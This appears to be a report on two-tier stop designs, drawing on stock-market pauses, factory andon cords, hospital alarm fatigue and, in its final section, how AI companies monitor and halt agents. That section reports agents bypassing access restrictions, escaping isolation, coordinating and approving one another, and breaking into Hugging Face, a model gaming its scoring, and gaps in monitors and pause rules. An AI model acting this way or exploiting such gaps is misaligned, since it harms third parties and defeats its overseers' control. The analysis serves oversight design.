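In 2025, shares entered 97,195 limit states, and 10,763 of them led to pauses. The LULD Operating Committee puts that rate at 11.1%, down from 11.7% in 2024.

| Time of day, 2025 | Limit states | Pauses | Conversion rate (own arithmetic) | Rate in 2024 (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 to 9:45 a.m. | 15,111 | 1,823 | 12.1% | 12.3% |
| 9:45 a.m. until 25 minutes before the close | 79,314 | 8,577 | 10.8% | 11.5% |
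| Last 25 minutes | 2,770 | 363 | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| Whole day | 97,195 | 10,763 | 11.1% | 11.7% |

About 86,000 limit states therefore ended within 15 seconds without a pause. An immediate halt would probably have caused many more than 10,763 pauses, though fewer than 86,000 extra ones, because a share can enter several limit states within five minutes and a single pause would have replaced them all. The proportion of limit states that led to a pause varied little across the day, and it barely changed in a year when the number of limit states rose by 29%.

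The conversion rate changed greatly over a longer period. Moise and Flaherty studied 78 trading days in 2014, when only 0.2% of limit states in Tier 2 shares lasted the full 15 seconds. Limit states fell from roughly 12,300 a day then to 389 in 2025, while pauses rose from 29 a day to 43 (own arithmetic). Differences in how the exchanges counted may explain part of the gap. Even so, the conversion rate depended far more on how easily a share entered a limit state than on how many shares needed a pause. A designer who sees a low conversion rate should check whether the window is clearing real problems or the trigger is too sensitive.

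A 5-second window could have caused many more pauses, even though more than 90% of the limit states in 2014 ended within five seconds. For every 1% of limit states still open after five seconds, it would have caused about 9,600 pauses over the period, four times the number that actually occurred (own arithmetic). The figures cannot show whether 15 seconds is the best length, because the exchanges used the same window in 2014 and 2025.

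A limit state can end without a pause even if prices have not returned to normal. For Tier 1 shares in 2014, the exchanges recorded a return to normal prices in 30% of cases. Another 61% ended under "other conditions", which included shares that still had a bid or offer outside the band. Moise and Flaherty warn that the exchanges defined these categories differently, so the percentages are rough.

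Some of the pauses may have been unnecessary too. Only about 16 Tier 1 pauses occurred in that period. The price returned to its earlier level within a minute of reopening after 87% of them, and after 46% of Tier 2 pauses. The stocks that recovered seem to have had a temporary shortage of orders, which the window is supposed to clear. Fifteen seconds may have been too short, or the auction may have attracted orders that a longer window would not have.

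Response times may differ at night, when fewer traders are probably active. US exchanges plan to begin overnight trading in December 2026 and have asked for temporary price bands during those hours, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The LULD Plan Participants intend to collect data on overnight trading and then use it to design new protections. Collecting data first also makes sense for any process whose responders work at a different speed on another shift.

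### Whether the change reduced pauses and bad trades

Trading pauses for large companies (Tier 1) fell under the two-tier rule, as its designers had hoped. Moise and Flaherty found 0.44 a day under the single-stock circuit breaker and 0.21 under the full version of Limit Up-Limit Down. But Tier 2 pauses rose from 0.49 a day to 29.19, about 60 times as many.

The window is unlikely to have caused that increase, because the exchanges changed the trigger at the same time. The new rule reacted to bids and offers instead of completed trades, so a rarely traded share could pause without anyone buying or selling it. Its bands were also narrower than the old limits, especially for Tier 2. In addition, it covered the first 15 minutes of the trading day, which the old rule left out. Those minutes accounted for 24% of the Tier 2 pauses.

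Another 36% came in the five minutes after 9:45 a.m. The bands used to be twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading, and when they narrowed at 9:45, some unchanged bids and offers were left outside them. The exchanges removed the wider opening bands in February 2020, although their analysis had suggested that the number of shares entering a limit state at the open could quadruple. They expected traders to adapt by keeping their prices within the narrower bands.

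Poorly chosen reference prices also caused some triggers. Until July 2016, a share that did not trade in the opening auction started the day with a reference price halfway between its opening bid and offer, which could be far from any realistic value. The exchanges switched to the previous day's closing price, and the SEC reports that the number of pauses then fell.

The evidence on prices is mixed. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, short-lived price swings were less common under the new rule than before any single-stock rule existed. They found some evidence that the new rule improved on the circuit breaker, but this result depended on their method. Moise and Flaherty used cancelled trades as a measure of mistaken ones and found no fall, but the exchanges' own assessment found fewer cases in which a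 share had six or more cancelled trades in a day.

The SEC made Limit Up-Limit Down permanent in 2019. It suggested that Moise and Flaherty's less favourable results might reflect the faulty opening prices, which the exchanges had since corrected. Most of this research comes from the regulator's staff or from the exchanges that run the rule. The evidence gives reasonable support for using a window with large, heavily traded shares. For smaller ones, too much changed at once to isolate the effect of the 15-second window.

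### Straddle states, which have no clock

Limit Up-Limit Down has another abnormal condition, the "straddle state", with no automatic time limit. It occurs when the best bid or offer is outside the band but the share is not in a limit state. If the highest bid for the $25 share is $23.50 and the cheapest offer is $26, people can still buy at $26, but nobody can sell at $23.50. If trading looks abnormal, the listing exchange may pause it but does not have to.

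Most straddle states end quickly. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) reports 2,073,497 straddle states in Tier 2 shares between May and August 2014. More than 4,000 of them lasted between 5 and 30 minutes, and more than 4,000 others lasted longer. As of November 2016, no exchange had used its power to declare a pause.

Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm working for the SEC, examined 609 trading days from August 2014 to December 2016. On an average day, 141 straddle states lasted at least five minutes, and about 14% of those lasted more than five hours of the six-and-a-half-hour trading day. The firm also found 156 cases in which a share spent more than 30 minutes of a day in straddle states, though none lasted five minutes. A limit on total time over the day would have caught all of these cases, which a five-minute clock that restarted after every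 brief recovery would have missed.

The unused power could mean that people rarely order a stop when it is left to their discretion, or that the exchanges judged a pause would do no good. No trades took place in more than 75% of the long straddle states, which mostly affected small, rarely traded shares. The LULD Operating Committee considers straddle states much less important than limit states because they show a wide gap between buyers and sellers when nobody is trading. If so, letting them continue does little harm, and an automatic pause would interrupt a share that was barely trading.

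### The market-wide halts of March 2020

A separate rule stops the whole stock market immediately, with no window, based on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

Before 2020, the exchanges had used a market-wide halt only once, in 1997. In 2020 they used it four times in eight trading days as COVID-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times of these four halts, all triggered at the 7% threshold.

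| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Index at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The working group, made up of representatives of the exchanges and large financial firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. No second halt followed at 13% on any of the four days. However, nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

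The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, before most of the shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. The working group considered whether to prevent such early halts and recommended no change. Index futures had already fallen overnight as far as the rules allowed, so the drop did not depend on a few odd trades in the first second.

An immediate halt suits this trigger better than it would suit a price move in a single share. One bad order can push a small company's share price to the edge of its band, but a 7% fall in the index requires large losses across many companies. False alarms are therefore less likely, and no individual trader could resolve a real alarm in 15 seconds.

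The market-wide rule can also detect a slow decline that the price bands would miss. The bands move with recent prices, so a Tier 1 share that fell steadily by 1% a minute would stay inside its 5% band while losing about a quarter of its value in half an hour (own arithmetic). The market-wide rule measures the fall from the previous day's close, so it triggers at 7% however long the index takes to fall that far. A designer whose local trigger responds to sudden changes needs a second trigger that responds to the total change.

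Halts can have side effects, though economists disagree about how serious they are. In research reviewed by Moise and Flaherty, Subrahmanyam suggested that traders hurry to trade when they see a halt approaching, which could trigger it sooner. Goldstein and Kavajecz found behaviour consistent with this before the 1997 halt. Brogaard and Roshak found that single-stock circuit breakers reduced extreme price movements but made prices slower to reflect new information.

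### Does a window give a bad process more time?

One objection to a window is that a faulty process keeps running while people look for the cause. This happened at Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of faulty software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, staff had installed new code on only seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent a flood of unwanted orders. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse.

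Knight had only an alert and no automatic halt. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a five-minute window followed by a halt would have cost roughly $50 million, far less than running for 45 minutes but far more than an immediate halt (own arithmetic, assuming the loss built up evenly). The episode also shows that a hurried responder can spread a fault instead of fixing it.

Limit Up-Limit Down waits 15 seconds before pausing trading, but nobody can trade beyond its price band during that time, so the band works as a local hold. The old circuit breaker paused trading only after someone had traded at a bad price. The new rule can therefore still prevent trades that the immediate halt would have allowed, even though it waits longer.

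That reply works only if the hold limits whatever is causing the damage. A price band limits how bad each trade can be, but not how many trades a broken program makes. The single-stock circuit breakers were already in force in August 2012, but they did not stop Knight from buying and selling huge numbers of shares at permitted prices. Knight needed a limit on its own orders or on the total value of the shares it could hold, set low enough that it could afford a few minutes of faulty trading.

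### Conditions that favour each response

The US market uses all three responses. It halts immediately after a large fall in the index, gives a single share 15 seconds to leave a limit state, and usually lets trading continue in a straddle state. The table compares the conditions that favour each response.

A designer should check escape time and responder availability first, because either can make a window unsafe, however high the halt cost. The other conditions affect whether a workable window is worthwhile, which the cost model can estimate.

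| Condition | Immediate halt | Two-tier stop | Continue and record the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false alarms | Low | High, and responders can quickly recognise them | Almost all triggers are harmless |
| Escape time | Too short for anyone to investigate | Long enough to notice, investigate and halt, if necessary with a local hold | The fault does not spread |
| Reversibility | Even brief damage is permanent and serious | People can repair or afford the damage done during the window | People can correct all the damage later |
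| Halt cost | Small compared with the harm a real fault would do while the responder worked | High enough to justify a check, but lower than the cost of letting a real fault run | Higher than any harm the fault could do |
| Responder availability | Nobody can act in time | Someone can start well before the window closes | Nobody needs to act now, but someone reviews the records |

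## How people defeat the design, and what to measure

A two-tier stop can have a window of the right length and still fail because of the people who run it. The fault may go unreported, the responder may clear it without investigating, or a manager may keep the process running after the window expires.

### When nobody triggers

In 2007, workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the andon cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Both figures come from a 2007 BBC News report, *The triumph of lean production*, which Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) quotes. Plant size cannot explain the thousandfold gap between these plant-wide totals. Even if Georgetown had ten times as many workers, each would have pulled the cord 100 times as often on average (own arithmetic).

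The BBC blamed "generations of mistrust" between Ford's workers and managers. Graban, who writes Lean Blog, also thinks Ford's workers had learned that reporting problems was unsafe. Lean Blog points out that pulling the cord immediately lights a lamp with the worker's station number on it and brings a supervisor over. If the worker lets a defect pass instead, they go home at the usual time and someone else has to deal with the defect later.

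Liker told Graban that mistrust was only part of the explanation. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and had created team leader positions to answer the calls. Its finance department then compared Dearborn with a sister plant that built the same trucks without team leaders, and threatened to abolish the positions unless their value could be shown. According to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), the positions disappeared. Graban suggests that people more often stay silent because earlier reports changed nothing than because they are afraid. Dearborn may also have had fewer problems to report. Graban doubts it, but he gives no defect figures for either plant.

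It is unclear whether Ford has improved since. In Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Graban's contacts say that Ford's culture improved under Alan Mulally, who ran the company from 2006 to 2014, and then slipped back. Almost all of these contacts had left Ford by 2008.

The remedy depends on the cause. If workers fear blame, supervisors have to treat a false alarm as a good catch, even when the same worker is wrong repeatedly. If workers think reporting is futile, someone has to respond quickly and later tell them what happened to the problem. The evidence for either remedy is thin. Graban worked at a General Motors engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, where a new manager told 800 people that the era of blaming workers was over. The plant went from among the worst to the top quarter within a few years, but this is one eyewitness account, and the manager had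 also studied Toyota's other methods.

People can fail to trigger a stop even when no employer could punish them. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his clothing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on reporting by NBC Boston and the *Boston Globe*, says that more than a dozen people went by and two briefly tried to help. The inspector on duty was busy with the checklist for opening the station.

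Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, and it works at once. The riders may not have understood the danger or thought of the button, or they may have expected someone else to act. Some people may also hesitate because a sudden stop can injure other riders, which Perez mentions. On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time a fellow rider pressed the button, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). The woman escaped with a hand injury. Publicity about the first accident may have helped, but WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider was just ahead of her, so the emergency was hard to miss.

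The fire department in neighbouring Cambridge advises riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach an escalator (City of Cambridge, *Escalator Safety*, 2026). The advice is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether it works. Where a sensor can recognise the fault, a designer can add one so that triggering the stop does not depend on a bystander.

### When responders clear triggers by habit

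Hospital monitors produce so many alarms that nurses learn to ignore them. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that adult intensive care produces about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds (own arithmetic), and that more than 80% require no clinical action. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications on this loss of responsiveness and found it linked to delayed responses, stress and burnout.

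A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said they would silence an alarm without checking if the same one kept sounding for a patient who had been there several days. Another described a colleague who missed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure because someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm. In one study cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue had led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Most of this evidence is self-reported. Michels and colleagues found that researchers usually measured alarm fatigue with questionnaires, and only six studies observed behaviour or measured alarms and responses directly.

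Responders can also trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and the errors were frequent, so the drop may be a different size in real clinics. A control panel that labels a trigger "probably harmless" could still have a similar effect on its responder.

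Scrutiny can also decline gradually. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews. The agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They think habit is the better explanation, because reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of a growing backlog, so a long response time does not prove that the reviewer checked carefully.

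People who supervise agents as they work also let mistakes through. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of requests for actions that went beyond the task, depending on which of three permission systems they used.

The obvious countermeasure is to send responders fewer harmless triggers. Michels and colleagues list customised alarms, training and changes to procedures among the options, but their review did not assess the quality of the studies behind them. Better information may also help, since *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes some careless approvals to prompts that show a command without its effect on the user's files. Adding the machine's reasons is less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not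 consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, but tested neither.

Planted faults directly measure how often responders wrongly clear a fault. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends slipping harmless but clearly wrong proposals into a reviewer's work and blocking them before they take effect. A useful test needs many planted faults. In the earlier cost example, the window was worthwhile only if responders wrongly cleared fewer than about 4.3% of real faults. They would have to catch 69 planted faults in a row for the company to be 95% confident of meeting that standard (own arithmetic). If they missed 3 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Either result means little if responders can recognise the tests or if real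 faults are harder to spot.

### When managers stretch the window or punish halts

Managers see the cost of a halt immediately, but the harm from a fault may appear later in someone else's budget. When Graban worked at Livonia in the mid-1990s, a machining worker told him that management wanted to keep the line running when the worker wanted to stop it for quality checks. In 2026, Graban read roughly sixty anonymous reviews by workers at three Ford plants and found much the same language. He warns that the sample is too small and unsystematic to establish how the plants operate.

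A manager can also defeat the rule without changing the timer, by giving the responder another job. In 2019, an employee at a West Virginia truck plant owned by Hino, a Toyota subsidiary, wrote that team leaders were normally covering a workstation and not really available to help.

Stretching the window often looks harmless, but it can do much more damage when the harm rate is higher than assumed. In the earlier worked example, lengthening the window from 5.2 to 15 minutes raises the average cost only from 13.1 to 17.5. If the harm rate is 50 per minute instead of 5, the same change raises the average cost from 36.5 to 85 (own arithmetic). A manager who has seen several long windows end well may not know which harm rate applies.

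The main countermeasure is a backstop that no manager can extend, with an automatic halt when time runs out. Stock exchanges have the power to pause shares in straddle states but have not used it, which gives some support for making the halt automatic. Where a process needs extensions, someone who is not responsible for output should approve them and record a reason each time. Companies can also stop counting halts against the team that called them. I have no data on how well these last two measures work.

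### What to record

Five measurements reveal most of these failures, though each can mislead on its own.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers per week, by team and shift | Whether people still report faults | A fall may mean fewer faults or more silence |
| Time to acknowledgement | Whether responders are free to come | Pressing a button quickly is not the same as going to look |
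| Clearing time | How long investigations take | The cleared cases leave out those that a halt cut short |
| Conversion rate | How often windows end in a global halt | It also depends on the triggers and the responders |
| Cleared triggers later found to be real | How often responders miss a real fault | Damage may take weeks to appear, and nobody may connect it to the trigger |

To interpret the first number, a company can compare it with the number of faults that later inspections find. If inspectors find 50 faults a week at a point where workers reported only two, the workers are missing faults or keeping quiet about them. For the last number, someone other than the original responder should recheck a random sample of cleared triggers, because waiting for complaints would miss every fault that nobody traced back.

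### Correcting the clearing times

An average of only the cleared cases understates how long investigations take, because a halt cuts off the slowest ones before the responder can finish. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, standard in medical statistics, corrects for this by counting each unfinished case as lasting at least until the halt.

Suppose a company has records of ten investigation windows. The first five had a 3-minute limit. Responders cleared three of them, after 1, 2 and 2 minutes, and the other two ended in a halt. The company then raised the limit to 6 minutes. Responders cleared four of the next five, after 1, 2, 4 and 5 minutes, and the other ended in a halt. The seven cleared windows took 2.4 minutes on average.

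At each clearing time, the method multiplies the share of cases still open by the fraction of the remaining cases that responders did not clear. The method drops cases from the count after they reach their time limit, but does not treat them as cleared.

| Minute | Cases open just before | Cleared | Cut off by a halt | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8/10 = 80% |
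| 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 80% × 5/8 = 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% × 2/3 = 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% × 1/2 = 17% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 17% |

Adding up the share open during each minute gives the average time spent on a case in the first 6 minutes:

1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.17 = 3.3 minutes

The true average is higher still, because about one in six cases would remain open after 6 minutes, and the data don't show for how long. If every window had the same limit, the last column would be the share of all cases still open at each minute.

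The table also gives the resolution rate for the cost model. In the fifth minute, responders cleared one of the two cases still open. With a halt cost of 100, waiting through that minute is worthwhile if the open cases do less than 50 of harm per minute on average. Two cases are far too few for a real decision, so a company would want data from many more windows before relying on the later rows.

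The method assumes that the cases cut off at 3 minutes were no harder than the others still open at that point. This is reasonable if the company changed the limit for every case at once. The assumption fails if override signals end the worst cases early, or if managers extend only the windows that look promising, so discretionary extensions bias the data as well as weakening the rule.

### Reading the conversion rate and retuning the window

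A low conversion rate can come from good responders or careless ones. Suppose two plants each have 100 triggers and five global halts, a conversion rate of 5%. At the first plant, only five triggers are real faults, and all five lead to a halt. At the second, 20 are real, and responders wrongly clear 15 of them. Only a later check of the cleared triggers can show the difference. Oversensitive triggers also lower the rate, as they probably did in the stock market in 2014.

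A high conversion rate is also ambiguous. The window may be too short, the responders may be late, or the triggers may be so accurate that most of them warrant a halt. In the earlier worked example, the best window has a conversion rate of 10.5% when nine in ten triggers are false alarms and 52.5% when half are (own arithmetic), so no single target rate suits every process.

A company that wants to retune its window should therefore look first at wrong clearances and late acknowledgements. If either is a problem, lengthening the window would lower the conversion rate without making the checks more careful or the responders more available. If both are satisfactory, the company can put the corrected clearing times into the cost model, keeping the escape time as the upper limit. It also helps to change one thing at a time, whereas the stock exchanges changed their trigger and window together.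 Setting the review date in advance makes managers less likely to lengthen the window in the week after an expensive halt.

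## How AI companies stop their agents now, and what the law requires

In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that can pause an AI agent and ask a person to review it. In August, after some of its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI gave its staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alarm was false before pausing the activity. This rule is close to a two-tier stop, but a person still has to carry out the halt.

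### A monitor that pauses one session

OpenAI built the July monitor after a model designed to work alone for very long periods did things its users had not wanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from an internal test. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the general instructions for the task were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After about an hour of trying, the model got past the restrictions on outside access and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and went on to use it.

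Most controls on agents check one action at a time. OpenAI found that each action could look acceptable even when the whole sequence had a result nobody would have approved, so its new monitor reads the entire run. If it finds signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines the work and may let it continue if the alarm was false.

The monitor's alarm is the trigger, the paused session is a local hold, and the user is the responder. OpenAI does not describe a deadline for the user, a default if the user never replies, or any point at which trouble in one session would stop others. The missing deadline does little harm if the session stays paused until someone returns and the pause stops every action, but in common agent frameworks a pause often fails to stop every action. The lack of a wider halt is more serious, because if the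 same model were misbehaving in fifty sessions, each user might see one odd case and clear it.

The user may also be a poor choice of responder, because they asked for the work and want it finished. At Toyota, a team leader makes that decision instead.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more than before and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gives no numbers. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. OpenAI has since restored limited access to the model and tuned the monitor to interrupt people less often.

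OpenAI also has a slower monitor for the coding agents its staff use. According to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a language model reads the full record of each session and rates its severity within 30 minutes of the session's end. It alerts safety and security staff to possible problems but cannot block an action. In about five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is roughly seven a day (own arithmetic), few enough for people to investigate each one properly. But if an agent did damage in the first hour of a ten-hour session, this monitor would not alert anyone for at least nine hours. OpenAI cannot yet say with confidence how many problems the monitor misses.

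### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when agents in the tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that Perez cites. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

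| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity takes down an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| By 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and agents regain contact with each other and the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
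| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI began stopping the tests eight days after the break-in started, by which time Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. A shorter investigation window would have made no difference, because nothing had triggered one.

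The outage on 4 July started an investigation, but the responders closed it too soon. They repaired the damage they could see and removed the exposed passwords, and the tests resumed. The people leading the response did not know about the message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Responders need the earlier warnings as well as the latest one to show that a fault is gone.

Many of the agents were working on tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken task or stop safely, which might prevent some triggers.

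The agents also gave one another permission. One paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline. An approval is useful only if the agents cannot issue it themselves. Perez similarly argues that stop commands should run on machinery that the agent can neither judge nor disable.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new procedure. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern.

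If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule covers training and tests that involve software tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models. For Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might be capable of critical cyberattacks, the monitoring requirement covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

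It is less clear what happens when the investigation window expires. Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI wrote in both of its August posts that the teams are "expected" to pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes a procedure for people to follow. If nobody answers the page, a rule that relies on staff lets the run continue, as with the presignal fire alarm when the control room is empty. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. A timer that halts the run after 30 minutes without a response would be much easier to build, because it would not have to judge whether the problem was real.

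The two periods can add up to an hour before anyone has to act (own arithmetic). OpenAI describes no extra restriction on the flagged activity during that hour, so containment depends on the isolated environment around it, the kind of barrier the agents got past in July. Even in that incident, an hour would have been short enough if the alarm had come early. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from that incident, so this is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a different one.

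Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses an immediate halt in its tests. Fortune reports that the company's system scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Halting one test task disrupts little work, so investigating first would save almost nothing.

| Control | During the check | Who checks | Time limit | If nobody acts |
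|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding-agent monitor | The session is already over | Safety and security staff | None described | Nothing more happens |
| OpenAI's session monitor | The session is on hold | The user | None described | Not described |
| OpenAI's August rule | No extra restriction described | Safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes from the page | No automatic halt described |
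| Anthropic's test blocker | The task is already over | A person | None described | The task has still ended |

### The company-wide pauses of 2026

OpenAI's 30-minute rule stops one training run or test. The company's leaders have so far decided whether to stop more than that. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restarted workloads one at a time, moving safety research to the more secure environments first.

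On 18 August the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused great cost and delay, but gave no figure for either.

In the broader pause in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training and internal use resumed on 1 October, so the 11-day pause began about 20 September (own arithmetic). OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

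Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they found, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort.

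Outside checks on these repairs are limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

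Anthropic disclosed in *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts* on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Perez notes that the same document revealed two earlier interruptions. In February, Anthropic rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding that it was exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and in April it froze some of its training environments. It had announced neither at the time. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often AI companies halt their own work, so a conversion rate calculated from public announcements would be meaningless.

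### How often people stop a harmful system

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to see how often anything stopped the system involved. He had two language models from rival companies classify 1,400 incidents independently, then settled their disagreements under rules set in advance. After he excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

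Under Perez's method, a withdrawal after the harm was over does not count as a stop. In one case, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case still counts as having no stop.

Institutions (companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers) accounted for 209 of the 241 stops, and technical cutoffs inside the system accounted for the other 32. Perez also classified what was missing in the cases where nothing stopped the system. The table's figures for stopped incidents and unused stops are this report's calculations from his published percentages and totals.

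| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | A stop was available but unused | Legal authority was missing | Technology was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an output for people to use | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over many steps with little supervision | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Perez emphasises that when a highly autonomous system had no available stop, the reason was usually missing technology. In 47 of the 82 unstopped incidents involving such systems (57%), somebody could have stopped the system but did not (own arithmetic from his figures). An automatic halt at the end of the investigation window is meant for these cases, but it works only if something triggers it.

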